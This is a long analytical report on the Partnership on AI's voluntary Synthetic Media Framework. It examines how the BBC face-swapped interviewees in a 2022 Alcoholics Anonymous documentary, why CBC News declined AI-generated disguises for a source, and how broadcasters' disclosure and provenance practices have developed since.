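# The BBC and the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework

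## What the Framework asks, and what the BBC agreed to in 2023

*Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which the Partnership on AI (PAI) calls the Framework, is a set of twenty voluntary recommendations on making and sharing synthetic media. PAI uses that term for images, audio or video that someone has generated or modified, commonly with AI, and that an average person often could not tell from a recording. The Framework does not cover synthetic text, though PAI thinks it may be useful there too. PAI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, media organisations, universities and civil society groups, published the Framework on 27 February 2023. Ten organisations, including the BBC, joined at the launch; PAI calls them supporters.

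### Why PAI took up AI-generated media

Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM founded PAI in 2016 to advance public understanding of AI and develop good practice, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*. Its membership has since expanded well beyond technology firms to include organisations such as UNICEF and the Associated Press. Businesses still provide 53% of its revenue and philanthropy provides 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

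The BBC joined the Partnership on AI in November 2018, at the same time as the New York Times and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. When it announced the new members, the Partnership on AI (2018) said it wanted media organisations in particular because AI-made news and imagery might undermine what people see and believe, and because AI might also help to verify it.

Six months later, at the end of May, the three organisations held a workshop at the BBC's Old Broadcasting House in London. Claire Leibowicz of PAI, BBC head of technology forecasting Laura Ellis and Sam Gregory of WITNESS described it in *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (2019). People from Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft, Agence France-Presse and the Canadian broadcaster CBC attended. They discussed how a news organisation could mark its output as genuine in a way that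 platforms would recognise, how smaller newsrooms could get access to detection tools, and how to tell the public about manipulation that the naked eye cannot see. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), PAI gave three worries as the background to its work that spring: political deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) had begun to appear, AI-generated intimate imagery was victimising women, and newsrooms feared that people would dismiss their real footage as fake. The last worry applies to a broadcaster even if it never makes synthetic media.

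In September 2019 the Partnership on AI set up a Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity, with the BBC as one of its initial members. The committee's first job was to oversee the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that detects fakes. Facebook funded the contest, as Kahn (2019) reported in *Alarmed By Deepfake Videos, Facebook Creates Contest to Detect Them*. The Framework came out of the committee's later work. Most of it is addressed to people who are willing to disclose their use of synthetic media, while detection is meant to catch those who hide it.

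### How PAI wrote it, and who joined

Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023. The Framework's website, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, describes a steering committee and a working group that each met every two weeks, three meetings of the wider programme membership, one-to-one conversations, public comments and sessions with a group of synthetic media startups. More than 50 organisations took part, and the Partnership on AI (PAI) counts over 100 stakeholders who gave feedback. PAI was the "primary arbiter" of the wording, so a listed supporter might have worded parts of it differently. PAI deliberately limited governments' involvement, and Leibowicz confirmed in an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that policymakers were not active in the drafting.

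The ten launch partners were Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and three startups that sell synthetic video or voices: Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Meta and Microsoft followed in June 2023 and Google in July. The Partnership on AI then added Code for Africa, Meedan, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Thorn and Truepic, which brought the total to 18 (*PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework*).

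### Three roles and two kinds of disclosure

The recommendations depend on what an organisation does. Builders, including AI companies, open-source developers and app stores, make the tools and infrastructure. Creators make the content, and PAI counts people who commission synthetic media as creators even if someone else operates the software. Distributors publish or host the content. An organisation can hold several roles; a broadcaster that commissions a programme and then airs it is both creator and distributor. In its case study *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*, published by PAI in 2024, the BBC noted that the Framework handles these two roles separately and asked whether a creator that also distributes has extra responsibility.

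PAI divides distributors into active and passive channels. An active channel, such as the BBC, makes editorial decisions and mostly carries its own material. A passive channel, such as TikTok, mostly hosts what other people upload. An editor can check consent and labelling before broadcast, but a platform can usually check a video only after a user has posted it, so the recommendations for platforms are mainly about finding harmful items and dealing with them quickly.

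Disclosure, meaning telling people that content is synthetic, applies to all three roles and comes in two forms. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a caption reading "this image was made with AI" or a narrator's statement. Indirect disclosure is information in the file that software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. (The Framework lists "watermarking" under direct disclosure, which makes sense only for visible watermarks, like a logo in the corner of a picture.) WITNESS's *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) stresses that indirect disclosure works only if everyone in the chain cooperates. Toolmakers have to write the information into the file, creators have to leave it alone, and distributors have to show it to viewers.

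The example of indirect disclosure that PAI names most often is C2PA, an open technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the record, which it calls a Content Credential, to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file. When someone generates an image with a tool that supports the standard, the tool

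1. records that the file is new,
2. attaches a statement that AI generated it,
3. logs the tool and the time, and
4. signs the whole record cryptographically and embeds it in the file.

Compatible software adds later edits to the history. Anyone can run the file through a checker. A "valid" result means nobody has altered the record or the content since signing, and "trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list of recognised signers.

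A missing credential proves very little, because the file may have come from a tool that does not support the standard, or a screenshot or careless re-export may have removed the record. Invisible watermarks survive screenshots and re-exports better, but they hold little data and people can sometimes remove or forge them. C2PA therefore recommends combining credentials with watermarks and fingerprinting, which computes a number from the pixels or sound so that software can match a stripped file to its record. The standard has reached version 2.4, and by May 2026 its testing programme had passed 54 products from 31 companies. None of these methods helps someone watching a film on an ordinary television, who cannot inspect the file and can rely only on direct disclosure.

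### The practices that bear on a broadcaster

Practices 10 and 11 are for creators. Under practice 10, creators should be open with their audiences about how they obtained informed consent from the people whose images they manipulated, how they think about the ethics and limits of the technology, and what synthetic content can do, including its shortcomings and risks. PAI allows an exception on consent for "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". A published policy or a post about the work would cover the ethical part.

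Under practice 11, the central rule on disclosure, creators should disclose any synthetic parts of their work, especially where an audience that did not know about them would take the content differently. Disclosure is the default, but the word "especially" gives creators some discretion, because they judge where an uninformed audience would be misled. PAI also accepts direct disclosure, indirect disclosure or both, "depending on the use case and context", so a creator could satisfy practice 11, read on its own, with metadata that no viewer sees.

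Practice 15 sets a higher bar for active distributors such as broadcasters. They should avoid distributing unattributed synthetic content, and should not report on harmful synthetic media by others without labels and context clear enough that "no reasonable viewer or reader could take it to not be synthetic". Metadata would not meet this requirement. The requirement is the nearest thing in the Framework to a measurable standard, since one could show a programme to viewers and ask whether they took the content to be real. Under practice 14, a distributor that finds it has unknowingly put out harmful synthetic content should correct this promptly. This would apply to a newsroom that airs a viewer's clip and later learns that it was fake.

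Under Practice 13, both active and passive distributors should publish an accessible policy on synthetic media and try to enforce it. The BBC has since issued AI guidance for producers that covers face swapping, as the trade magazine Broadcast reported.

Under practice 16, active distributors should work towards provenance infrastructure for both real and synthetic footage, with C2PA as the suggested route. This addresses the newsrooms' worry of 2019, since a signed record lets a broadcaster show that a clip is its own. The BBC was furthest along on this practice. In 2019, BBC Research & Development (R&D) had formed Project Origin, a news provenance group, with CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times, and the group later co-founded C2PA. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, later named the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as trial participants for certificates that tie a signature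 to a verified publisher. The certificates confirm the publisher's identity, not the quality of its journalism. By September 2025, BBC R&D was also working with Sony on the C2PA standard, according to Advanced Television's *BBC R&D, Sony collaborate on C2PA compliant standards* (2025).

Under Practice 17, an active channel should make sure before distributing synthetic content that both its creator and the people it depicts have given informed consent, even if they had already agreed to its creation. Someone who agrees to be filmed and have the footage altered may not want it shown on national television. But the wording seems too broad. It has no exception for satire or art, so read literally, a broadcaster could not air a satirical deepfake of a politician without the politician's consent, even though PAI lists satire among the responsible uses.

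The other practices matter less to the BBC. Practices 1 to 3 apply to everyone and concern research, shared learning and reducing harm. They list entertainment, art, satire, education and research as responsible uses but not journalism, though PAI says the list is not exhaustive. Under Practices 4 to 9, builders should explain their tools' limits, provide ways to disclose synthetic content, make outputs detectable and publish rules of use. Under Practice 12, all distributors should disclose other people's synthetic content when they detect it with confidence. Under Practices 18 to 20, platforms should find harmful items and label, demote or remove them. They should also teach users what the rules allow.

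Appendix B lists fourteen harms that supporters should seek to mitigate:

- impersonation to gain information or privileges, fraud, extortion and blackmail
- deceptive or harassing calls and messages, bullying, and the exploitation of children
- non-consensual intimate or sexual content
- disinformation, defamation, and incitement to hatred or violence
- manipulation of elections and markets, espionage, and fake identities in bulk to manufacture public opinion

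Every item on the list involves deceiving, exploiting or attacking someone. The list doesn't include well-meant uses that go wrong, such as a disguise that fails to protect the person behind it.

### What joining required

Supporters took on few formal obligations. They agreed to join PAI's "community of practice", a group that meets to compare experience, and to contribute "a yearly case example or analysis" on how the Framework applies to their technology or products. The website also listed one or two meetings during 2023. The joining terms did not commit supporters to carrying out all twenty practices, and PAI stated that it would not audit or certify anyone. It told readers to think of the Framework as "a constitution, not a set of laws", and WITNESS cautioned that it was no substitute for legislation. Outsiders immediately noticed the lack of enforcement, including the deepfake researcher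 Hany Farid, who told MIT Technology Review (2023) that voluntary guidelines "rarely work".

PAI's supporters did give it public accounts of something they had done. The original terms suggest one case a year from each supporter, but PAI lists only one for each of the 18. The BBC's appeared in March 2024.

In a careful statement at the launch, quoted in the Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, the BBC's director of research and development, Jatin Aythora, said the BBC was pleased to have contributed. Aythora added that principles for synthetic media had "enormous value" while many organisations were grappling with the subject. Aythora's only comment on what would change inside the BBC was that it looked forward to reflecting such work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate". Those guidelines already governed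 everything the BBC broadcast, and they continued to do so.

Engineers spoke for the BBC on the Framework, a document about consent and honesty with audiences. The BBC wrote in its case study that R&D "has driven" its work on the Framework, and described R&D as a department that develops and adopts technology with other BBC teams and liaises with them on responsible AI policy. It did not explain why R&D took the lead, but the choice is unsurprising, because the BBC had come to PAI through its technology staff and R&D was already building provenance tools. The Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity* (2022) announced that Aythora had joined PAI's board in October 2022. Aythora became vice-chair a year later and chair in March 2026. The BBC was therefore close to PAI when it reported on how well the Framework had worked, which matters when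 weighing its account. The programme it chose to report on, a documentary with face-swapped interviewees, was broadcast in December 2022, nearly three months before PAI published the Framework.

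## How the BBC replaced faces in a film about Alcoholics Anonymous

*I'm An Alcoholic: Inside Recovery*, a one-off documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), aired on BBC Two on 7 December 2022. Broadcast reported that day that AA had let cameras into its meetings for the first time and had allowed the filmmakers to interview three members, provided viewers could not identify them. By tradition, members do not disclose their identity outside meetings, and AA publishes a letter thanking the media for respecting this. The independent company Daisybeck Studios produced the film for the BBC. The graphics house Glassworks did the face swapping, which replaces a filmed person's face with another but keeps the original expressions and movements.

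Most of the public information about the film comes from two places. Broadcast interviewed the executive producer, Pamela Gordon, and the BBC's head of religion and ethics, Daisy Scalchi, who commissioned it. The BBC then gave its own account in its case study for the Partnership on AI, which appeared fifteen months after the broadcast. (The cover of the PDF calls it Adobe's submission. This is a mistake; the contents are the BBC's.)

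### Why the BBC did not blur the faces

The BBC's editorial guidelines allow footage of a person who wants to stay anonymous if the programme makers thoroughly blur or obscure the face and hair. The BBC prefers blurring to pixelation because someone could reverse the pixelation. The rule dates from at least 2010, when *Anonymity*, a BBC guidance note for programme makers, gave it in the same words.

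Gordon and Scalchi thought blurring was wrong for this film because it hides the expressions that make testimony moving, and the methods that conceal a face best also hide the most expression. The BBC judged that, with so many interviewees needing anonymity, the film would have lost much of its effect. Gordon also told Broadcast that blurring people "has connotations that they might have done something wrong", and Scalchi did not want the film to show alcoholics as "other". The team considered actors too, but felt that they would distance the audience from the contributors. Blurring obviously hides emotion. The claim that it suggests guilt is plausible, especially with a condition that people already judge, but the BBC offered no evidence for it.

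Earlier productions had used AI instead. David France's *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) followed gay men and lesbians fleeing persecution in Chechnya, and France had promised them that even their mothers would not recognise them. Thomson's *Digital Disguise* reports that 22 volunteers lent their faces to protect them. The filmmakers could have made the new faces undetectable, but they left a blurred halo around each one. They exaggerated it in the first twenty or so shots to teach viewers what to look for, France and the effects supervisor Ryan Laney explained in befores & afters' *How ‘Welcome to Chechnya’ used A.I. and machine learning techniques to mask* (2021). The BBC had itself used AI to protect the identities of four young people in *Hong Kong's Fight for Freedom*, a two-part series on the 2019 protests, according to BBC Select's *Young Hongkongers resort to violence to defend their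 way of life*.

### How Glassworks made the new faces

Duncan Buxton, Glassworks' chief operating officer, described the process to Broadcast. The studio

1. collects video of the face that will appear on screen, by filming someone specially or by using existing footage,
2. trains a machine-learning model on this video, so that the model learns what the face looks like,
3. runs software over the interview to identify the interviewee's expressions and match them to what the model has learned,
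4. replaces the face in every single frame, which produces a moving "mask" that imitates the interviewee's performance, and
5. composites the mask onto the original footage.

The altered face combines the interviewee's performance with another person's features. The result depends on how much of the second person's face the training data covers. A model cannot make a convincing smile for someone if its training data never shows them smiling, as Creative Bloq's *Uncovering deepfakes* explains, and much the same applies to head positions, lighting and lenses.

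This made the shoot unusually rigid. The team had to film all three main interviews and the replacement faces on the same day, under the same conditions. They also had to do the interviews early, partly to leave time for the effects work. Documentary makers normally wait to film their main interviews until they know what they need to ask, so the team lost some of their ability to follow what emerged during production. France's team instead started with footage they had shot on the run, then spent six days in a studio recreating the lighting of each scene for the volunteers.

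One interviewee's beard caused further problems because a beard has no sharp edge like a face's, which made it hard for the software to learn. The team tried various other beards to see which would best cover the real one. Disclosure added nothing to the production's cost, but the BBC reported that face swapping increased it, without saying by how much.

The team filmed the "deepfake faces" alongside the interviews, so the faces presumably belonged to real people who were on camera that day. In its case study, the BBC wrote of "synthetic faces" and "avatars" and never mentioned the people who supplied them.

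### Whether the voices changed too

The interviewees very likely spoke in their own voices, though the BBC never stated this outright. Broadcast described only altered faces, as did the BBC and Muir, in *I'm An Alcoholic*, a feature in the Independent. The narrator and the on-screen caption also mentioned only faces. The BBC's 2010 guidance required programme makers to tell audiences when another person's voice replaced a contributor's, so the narrator should have said so if the team had replaced the voices.

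People can recognise someone they know by voice. In a *Panorama* programme about gambling, the BBC blurred a man's face but didn't alter his voice, and his friends recognised him. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, found that the BBC had breached his privacy, according to iMediaEthics' *BBC's Interview with Anonymous Source Wasn't so Anonymous*. Face swapping may make recognition more likely than blurring does, because it deliberately keeps the person's expressions, and the 2010 guidance warned that the way someone gestures can identify them.

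How much this mattered depends on whether the three wanted to hide from the general public or from people who knew them well, a question programme makers had to ask under the guidance. An AA member whose family and friends already know might worry only about strangers. The BBC did not report how its interviewees answered. France replaced the voices in *Welcome to Chechnya*, and the BBC disguised a contributor's voice as well as her face in a later programme, according to the BBC's *What we're doing with AI*.

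### What the BBC told viewers

At the start of the film, the narrator said that all the recovering alcoholics "have had their faces changed by a cutting-edge computer program". The narrator called this deepfake technology and explained that it kept the anonymity AA requires while letting the film capture emotional stories. Later, an interviewee told viewers that the disguise was there because people can misunderstand and judge alcoholism, adding that "it doesn't matter that it's not my face". Whenever an interviewee appeared, a caption read "Faces have been digitally altered."

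The narration was much clearer than the caption. Someone who switched on halfway through would have learned from the caption that the faces were altered, which could mean retouching, and might not have realised that the features were someone else's. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), the Partnership on AI's review of the first eleven case studies, describes the caption as disclosing an AI-modified image, but the caption did not mention AI.

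Gordon wanted viewers to know about the deepfake, then ignore it and concentrate on the testimony. France, by contrast, used a halo to mark the altered faces in the picture itself.

### How the film measures up against the Framework

The BBC tested the film mainly against practice 11, on disclosure. The film does more than the practice requires by giving both spoken and written notices. The BBC did not mention indirect disclosure, but leaving it out is not a breach. Under practice 11, creators should also use any disclosure tools that builders provide, and the BBC did not say whether Glassworks' software had any. An embedded signal would be most useful if someone cut a clip from the film, because the clip would lack the narrator's explanation and cropping could remove the caption.

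One film is too little evidence to judge whether the BBC was working towards provenance systems, as practice 16 recommends. It is still odd that the BBC, which is so involved in C2PA, did not say whether the film carried a signed record.

The evidence on practice 10 is patchier. On informed consent, the BBC stated that all the interviewees agreed to face swapping before filming began, and that Daisybeck took care to make sure everyone understood the process. It did not say what the team told them, whether they saw the result before broadcast, or whether they could withdraw. Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* advise programme makers to ensure that participants understand exactly how the programme will disguise both image and voice, and other broadcasters would have found a description of that conversation useful. France's subjects had agreed to take part on condition that they approved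 the method. The BBC wrote that it had been able to assess the effect on its interviewees, but it gave no findings and explained that their experience was not the main topic. The only evidence of their reaction is encouraging but comes from the film's producer, Gordon, who told Broadcast that they were "really happy" with their human faces.

Practice 10 also asks creators to tell audiences about the limitations and risks of synthetic content. The BBC decided not to, arguing that going deeper would have been "inappropriate and irrelevant" when the disclosure was so clear. It seems right not to interrupt a television film about recovery to discuss the weaknesses of deepfakes. But the practice does not require the explanation to be in the programme, so the BBC could have put it on a web page. The case study discusses several risks, though few viewers would have looked for it on PAI's website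 more than a year later.

Practice 13 calls for a published policy on synthetic media. In response, the BBC referred to its public editorial guidelines, but the passage it quoted is about blurring, and it said this work was leading towards clear guidance on synthetic media. The BBC now requires direct disclosure where AI might materially mislead audiences and gives face swapping for anonymity as its example, according to the BBC's *AI Transparency*.

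The biggest gap concerns practice 17, under which a broadcaster should make sure that the people depicted have agreed to distribution. The interviewees knew they were making a television film, so their consent presumably covered the broadcast. But the face on screen in a face swap belongs to somebody else, who is arguably depicted too. That person's friends could have switched on BBC Two and seen them apparently talking about being an alcoholic. The BBC wrote nothing about who these people were or what they had agreed to. They may well have been performers who signed a release, in which case the BBC could have said so in a sentence. The volunteers in *Welcome to Chechnya* knew what their faces would be used for, and the BBC did specify a "consenting actor" when it described its later in-house tool in *Safer, smarter storytelling with AI* (2025).

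The BBC acknowledged that doing the work in-house would protect contributors further, because footage of their real faces would not have to go to an outside firm. It did not say how Glassworks had stored the original footage. France, who feared that a state might try to get his footage, used encrypted drives and editing computers that had never been online.

The BBC also checked the film against the harms listed in Appendix B and concluded that none was relevant. That is correct, but the list omits the problems this film was most likely to cause, which were that somebody would recognise one of the people interviewed or mistake the owner of a replacement face for an interviewee.

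### Whether the Framework shaped the film

In its case study, the BBC described disclosure as its "responsibility under the Framework". But the film aired before PAI published the Framework, so the filmmakers could only have followed PAI's guidance by working from a draft.

By the summer of 2022, the Partnership on AI (PAI) had held seven meetings and more than 25 separate sessions with interested parties, including media organisations, according to its *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). It then released a draft, the *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), for comment until 9 September. The draft already asked creators to disclose synthetic elements and obtain informed consent. The BBC had been on PAI's media integrity committee since PAI set it up, so some BBC staff very probably knew the text.

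There is no sign that the draft reached the people making the film. R&D handled the BBC's work with PAI, while Scalchi, on the religion side, commissioned the programme and an outside company produced it. Neither Scalchi nor Gordon mentioned PAI in their interviews with Broadcast, and the BBC did not mention a draft in its case study. There it quoted the 2023 wording of the rule, which stresses disclosure where not knowing "changes the way the content is perceived", rather than the public draft's clumsier "implicates the impact of the artifact". The quotation is only weak evidence that the filmmakers had not seen the draft, because anyone writing in 2024 would naturally quote the final version.

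A better reason for doubt is that the BBC did not need PAI to tell it to be open. Its 2010 guidance already required programme makers to tell audiences when a voice had been replaced, and disclosing a replaced face is a small extension of that rule. The BBC wrote that it was used to being transparent about edited material, in natural history programmes for example, and that the Framework's principles felt "well-aligned with our editorial policy and instincts". The film mostly fits the Framework, but the case does not show that the Framework changed it.

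The Partnership on AI went further on its web page about the case, writing that the BBC was able to make its disclosures "by applying the Framework". This is hard to reconcile with the dates. The BBC also claimed, more modestly and more believably, that the Framework had since given it a reference point for internal discussions about synthetic media.

### What viewers thought

On the same web page, PAI credits the disclosures with letting audiences see the interviewees "without the bias that is typically inherent with traditional anonymization techniques". The filmmakers aimed to avoid this bias, but the BBC had no evidence that they had succeeded. It wrote that it had not assessed what audiences thought of face swapping or whether they understood the notices, and that it would do follow-up work as the technology became more common.

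The BBC was a little inconsistent on this point too. It called the film a success and said the case study was concerned with how audiences perceived it, yet it could report only that the disclosure "felt" appropriate. Muir found the film "harrowing yet uplifting" and mentioned the altered faces without complaint, but Muir is only one critic. A basic test would not have been difficult. The BBC could have shown some viewers a blurred interview and others the face-swapped version, then asked both groups how much they trusted the speaker and the second group whether they had noticed the caption. France's team compared several disguises on student viewers before choosing one.

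### The questions the BBC left open

The case study is probably most useful for its list of things the BBC was unsure about. The BBC had assumed that face swapping was a less intrusive way to hide someone, and suggested research to test this. A more attractive face, for instance, might win an interviewee more sympathy than their own. The BBC also asked whether it would be appropriate to change a person's race. Keeping it leaves a clue to who they are, but changing it could distort the story, especially if they were talking about racism.

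The BBC also worried that a generated face might look too much like a real person, either the interviewee or a stranger. If Glassworks did use filmed faces, its method involved a resemblance to at least one real person, whose consent matters more than the BBC's question implies.

The BBC also asked whether being both creator and distributor brought extra duties. Practice 17 is a partial answer, since it calls for consent again at the distribution stage. But a broadcaster that airs its own commission has to ask itself the awkward questions about consent and labelling that a separate distributor might raise.

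Finally, the BBC feared that easy access to alternative faces would lead it to grant anonymity to people whom it should press harder to speak in public. In its 2010 guidance, it calls anonymity "not ideal", because audiences need to know who is speaking to judge their credibility, and tells programme makers to consider whether a person has something to hide beyond their identity. Blurring made the programme worse, which gave producers a reason to keep asking for a name. Face swapping does much less damage to the programme, so producers have less reason to ask. Gordon shared the BBC's concern, telling Broadcast on the day the film aired that she would hate to see filmmakers turn to deepfakes "as a default".

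## Why CBC News refused, and how broadcasters' practice has developed

CBC News, the English-language news service of launch partner CBC/Radio-Canada, also considered using AI to disguise someone and decided against it. One of its local teams was preparing a video report on online romance fraud. One victim, a teacher in his early fifties, had lost tens of thousands of dollars and had not told his family or friends. He would speak only if CBC hid his identity. CBC gave its account in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI*, with some details changed for privacy and business reasons.

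CBC's Journalistic Standards and Practices, its public rulebook, require full names except in rare cases where someone's safety or livelihood might be at risk. CBC accepted that this was one of them. It would normally have blurred the teacher's image and sped up or slowed down his voice, but the producers had found software that would turn footage of him into a virtual person of similar age and features, with a different voice. The main attraction was that the virtual person would keep his tone and emotions. The television staff were enthusiastic, but the Standards Office, which has the final say, turned them down, a decision CBC described as "quick and easy to make".

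### CBC's three reasons

CBC did not know what the software company would do with private data, including the original footage. It thought that probably no one would spend money trying to get the teacher's video, but that a source in a story that was more controversial or had legal consequences might have determined enemies.

CBC News also did not understand the software well enough to predict its output. The virtual face might resemble a real stranger, or its combination of features might identify the teacher. Exposing him would have broken CBC's rule against revealing details that could identify a source it has promised to protect.

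Finally, CBC was reluctant to invent identities. It rarely uses even pseudonyms, because names, faces and voices affect what an audience believes about a person. Even if CBC told viewers that a character was AI-generated, they would still form an impression of the character's personality, partly without noticing. CBC could not control that impression or be sure that it fitted the real man.

Better software and a better contract could address the concerns about data and chance resemblance, but not the objection to invented identities, which applies to any replaced face, however well made.

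CBC also doubted that labels would solve the problem. It thought too few people understood the technology, so some viewers would misunderstand even a labelled face. It would not accept "even a small possibility of misleading the audience", though it admitted it had no data on how likely this was.

The Framework would probably have allowed the project, given the man's consent and clear disclosure. CBC described its own standards as more restrictive. CBC also had to interpret PAI's list of harms broadly to cover the case, treating the virtual person as a form of disinformation that would harm the audience more than the source.

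### Whether the ban still stands

CBC News's editor-in-chief, Brodie Fenlon, later made the refusal a public rule in a blog post, which The Tyee (2026) dates to June 2023. CBC would not use AI "to generate voices or a new likeness for confidential sources". It would keep using voice modulation, blurring and silhouette, which it believed audiences understood well. The rule has no exception for labelled faces, documentaries or software that CBC runs itself.

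CBC published new AI guidelines on 25 November 2025. According to World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025), the guidelines make human oversight mandatory, and CBC promises in them that nobody will need to wonder whether its output is real or AI-generated. Patterson and Tailleur report in *AI in Canadian newsrooms* that CBC has strict policies against generating images or video, and that any AI-generated content needs full disclosure and advance approval from the standards office. Neither account mentions the 2023 rule on confidential sources, and requiring approval is softer than a ban. But the ban very probably still stands, because neither account suggests that CBC has relaxed it and a synthetic face would fit badly with the November 2025 promise.

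CBC's leaders have also made authenticity part of how they present the organisation. Yum (2026), the chief of staff of CBC News, who is helping to introduce AI there, predicted that the public "will demand the real". In the *2025-26 Annual Report*, Bertrand (2026), the CBC ombud, counted close to 60 complaints about such things as fake websites using CBC's logo and pictures of its journalists, and deepfakes of the prime minister. Because its own name appears in fakes, CBC has an extra reason to avoid making anything that resembles one.

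In its case study, CBC committed to considering these questions in upcoming reviews of its standards. It reviews them every five or six years and last did so in 2018, so the next update is overdue. Bertrand wrote in June 2026 that ten years had passed since the last update (eight, by CBC's own date) and that AI was perhaps the most obvious subject for the next one.

### Which picture is more accurate

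The BBC and CBC made different decisions but shared some views. CBC listed the preservation of emotion and tone as "truth-upholding", which is close to the BBC's reason for replacing faces in the Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) film. The BBC also shared CBC's worry that a new face could change what viewers think of the speaker.

CBC News and the BBC disagreed about whether blurring or replacing a face is the worse distortion. A blur removes information, and viewers can see that it is missing, whereas a replaced face adds false information where people are used to reading someone's character. For CBC, that ruled out face replacement, because the image would not be accurate "by any reasonable definition". The BBC gave most weight to the expressions, which still came from the interviewee.

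CBC seems right that a caption cannot stop people from forming first impressions. But its own standards allow re-enactments and simulated scenes if the audience can tell what they are. An actor who speaks a source's words from a transcript also has the wrong face and voice, and shows none of the source's real expressions. CBC could reply that audiences have been used to re-enactments for decades, whereas a face swap looks just like an ordinary interview. This is a good reply, but what audiences are used to can change, as CBC accepted when it wrote that people might approach synthetic media differently in "a distant future".

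If the makers of the AA film were right that viewers associate a blurred face with wrongdoing, blurring also seems to conflict with CBC's refusal to risk misleading anyone. CBC did not discuss this possibility.

The circumstances also differed. The BBC was making a whole documentary, partly about anonymity, with several people to disguise, a specialist effects company and a narrator who could explain the technique at the start. CBC had one man to disguise in a local news report and a commercial product that its staff did not understand. That product would also have replaced his voice, leaving less of him in the interview. And he was hiding from his family and friends, the people most likely to recognise his expressions.

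CBC does not treat documentaries differently from news, though many broadcasters would. Fenlon (2025), in *CBC News Response to the CBC Ombud 2024-2025 Report*, wrote that a one-minute TikTok explainer and a one-hour documentary have to meet the same standards. On that view, CBC's journalists could not have disguised the AA members with new faces even in a documentary.

### What the BBC's own tool changes

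The BBC has since built its own face-swapping system, which uses the face of a consenting actor and runs offline. It used the system in *Disclosure: Matched with a Predator*, broadcast in January 2025. This extended the BBC's use of face-swapping from a film about recovery to investigative journalism, which is closer to what CBC had considered.

An offline system largely resolves CBC's concern about data, because no software company needs to receive footage of the source's real face. The broadcaster still has to secure its own computers and limit who can see the original footage.

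Using an actor partly addresses the worry about resemblance. The team knows whose face will appear and has that person's consent, so it doesn't depend on whatever face a generator produces. The actor may still look like somebody else, as in any drama.

The evidence that face swapping hides a source's identity is fairly encouraging. Muştu and Ekenel (2025), in *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos*, evaluated the swapped faces for consistency, visual quality and anonymity, and concluded that the methods effectively hide identities. Wöhler, Ikehata and Aizawa (2024), in *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos*, cite an experiment in which people tried to identify public figures without knowing that their faces had been swapped. The swaps had a high success rate in disguising them. But both results concern faces, and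 a friend could still recognise a source's voice, gestures or story.

CBC's preferred methods are not perfectly safe either. Tech Policy Press' *AI can rebuild blurred faces* describes people using AI to complete a partly obscured face, which someone could then compare with databases. The completed face is a guess, so it might also lead to an innocent person. In an older case, a criminal hid their face with a spiral blur in Photoshop, and someone identified them by running the same tool in reverse.

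An in-house tool does not address CBC's reluctance to invent identities. Using an actor may make that problem slightly worse, because viewers see a real person who did not live through the events.

Timing also made television crews hesitate. A contributor to the European Broadcasting Union's *Deepfakes for good* (2023) explained that the swap could start only after the final edit, which crews considered too risky. The contributor recommended experimenting in new formats before situations that "might be a matter of life or death". This is sensible advice for a new technique, but the people in most danger often have the strongest reason to want a convincing disguise.

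### What British broadcasters have to disclose

CBC forbids replacing confidential sources' faces, while the BBC allows it but requires a notice. The BBC published its guidance on AI transparency for producers in January 2025 (Anderson, 2025, *BBC releases guidelines on AI transparency*). The BBC's requirement to tell viewers directly about face swapping is stricter than practice 11 of the Framework, which metadata alone can satisfy.

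The trade publication IBC quoted further BBC advice that it may help to explain "how and why" the BBC used AI, as well as saying that it did. The narration in the AA film explained this, but the caption alone did not. Outside producers should also talk to their commissioner about any use of AI that might need disclosure.

The BBC has told staff not to use generative AI for news stories or factual research, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. This presumably applies to using AI to write or research journalism, and not to face-swapping contributors, since the BBC has disclosure rules for that. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the BBC then gave AI more attention in its revised editorial guidelines, which replaced the 2019 edition on 1 September 2025.

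Ofcom chose not to write a special rule for synthetic media. On 3 April 2023, five weeks after PAI published the Framework, it told all its licensees in *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming* that it was confident the existing Broadcasting Code would protect audiences. It pointed to the rules on misleading material, accuracy in news, fairness and privacy, and advised broadcasters to consider whether their compliance processes needed to change.

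Ofcom also warned that audiences could be misled by deepfake footage of a real person in a way that was unfair to that person or invaded their privacy. This warning might help a stranger who happens to resemble a generated face, or someone who let a programme use their face without understanding how it would be used. Unlike PAI, Ofcom can find a broadcaster in breach, as it did when friends recognised the blurred gambler on *Panorama*.

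### CTV's survivors of sexual violence

In May 2025 *W5*, an investigative programme on the Canadian network CTV, gave people new faces in a documentary, something CBC had ruled out. *Sleeping with the Enemy* is about men who drug, rape and film their partners and trade the videos online. *W5* replaced the faces of survivors and of some people close to them, including one survivor's husband. In CP24's *The face isn't real, but her story is* (2025), it gave almost the same reason as the BBC, that viewers struggle to feel for someone they cannot properly see.

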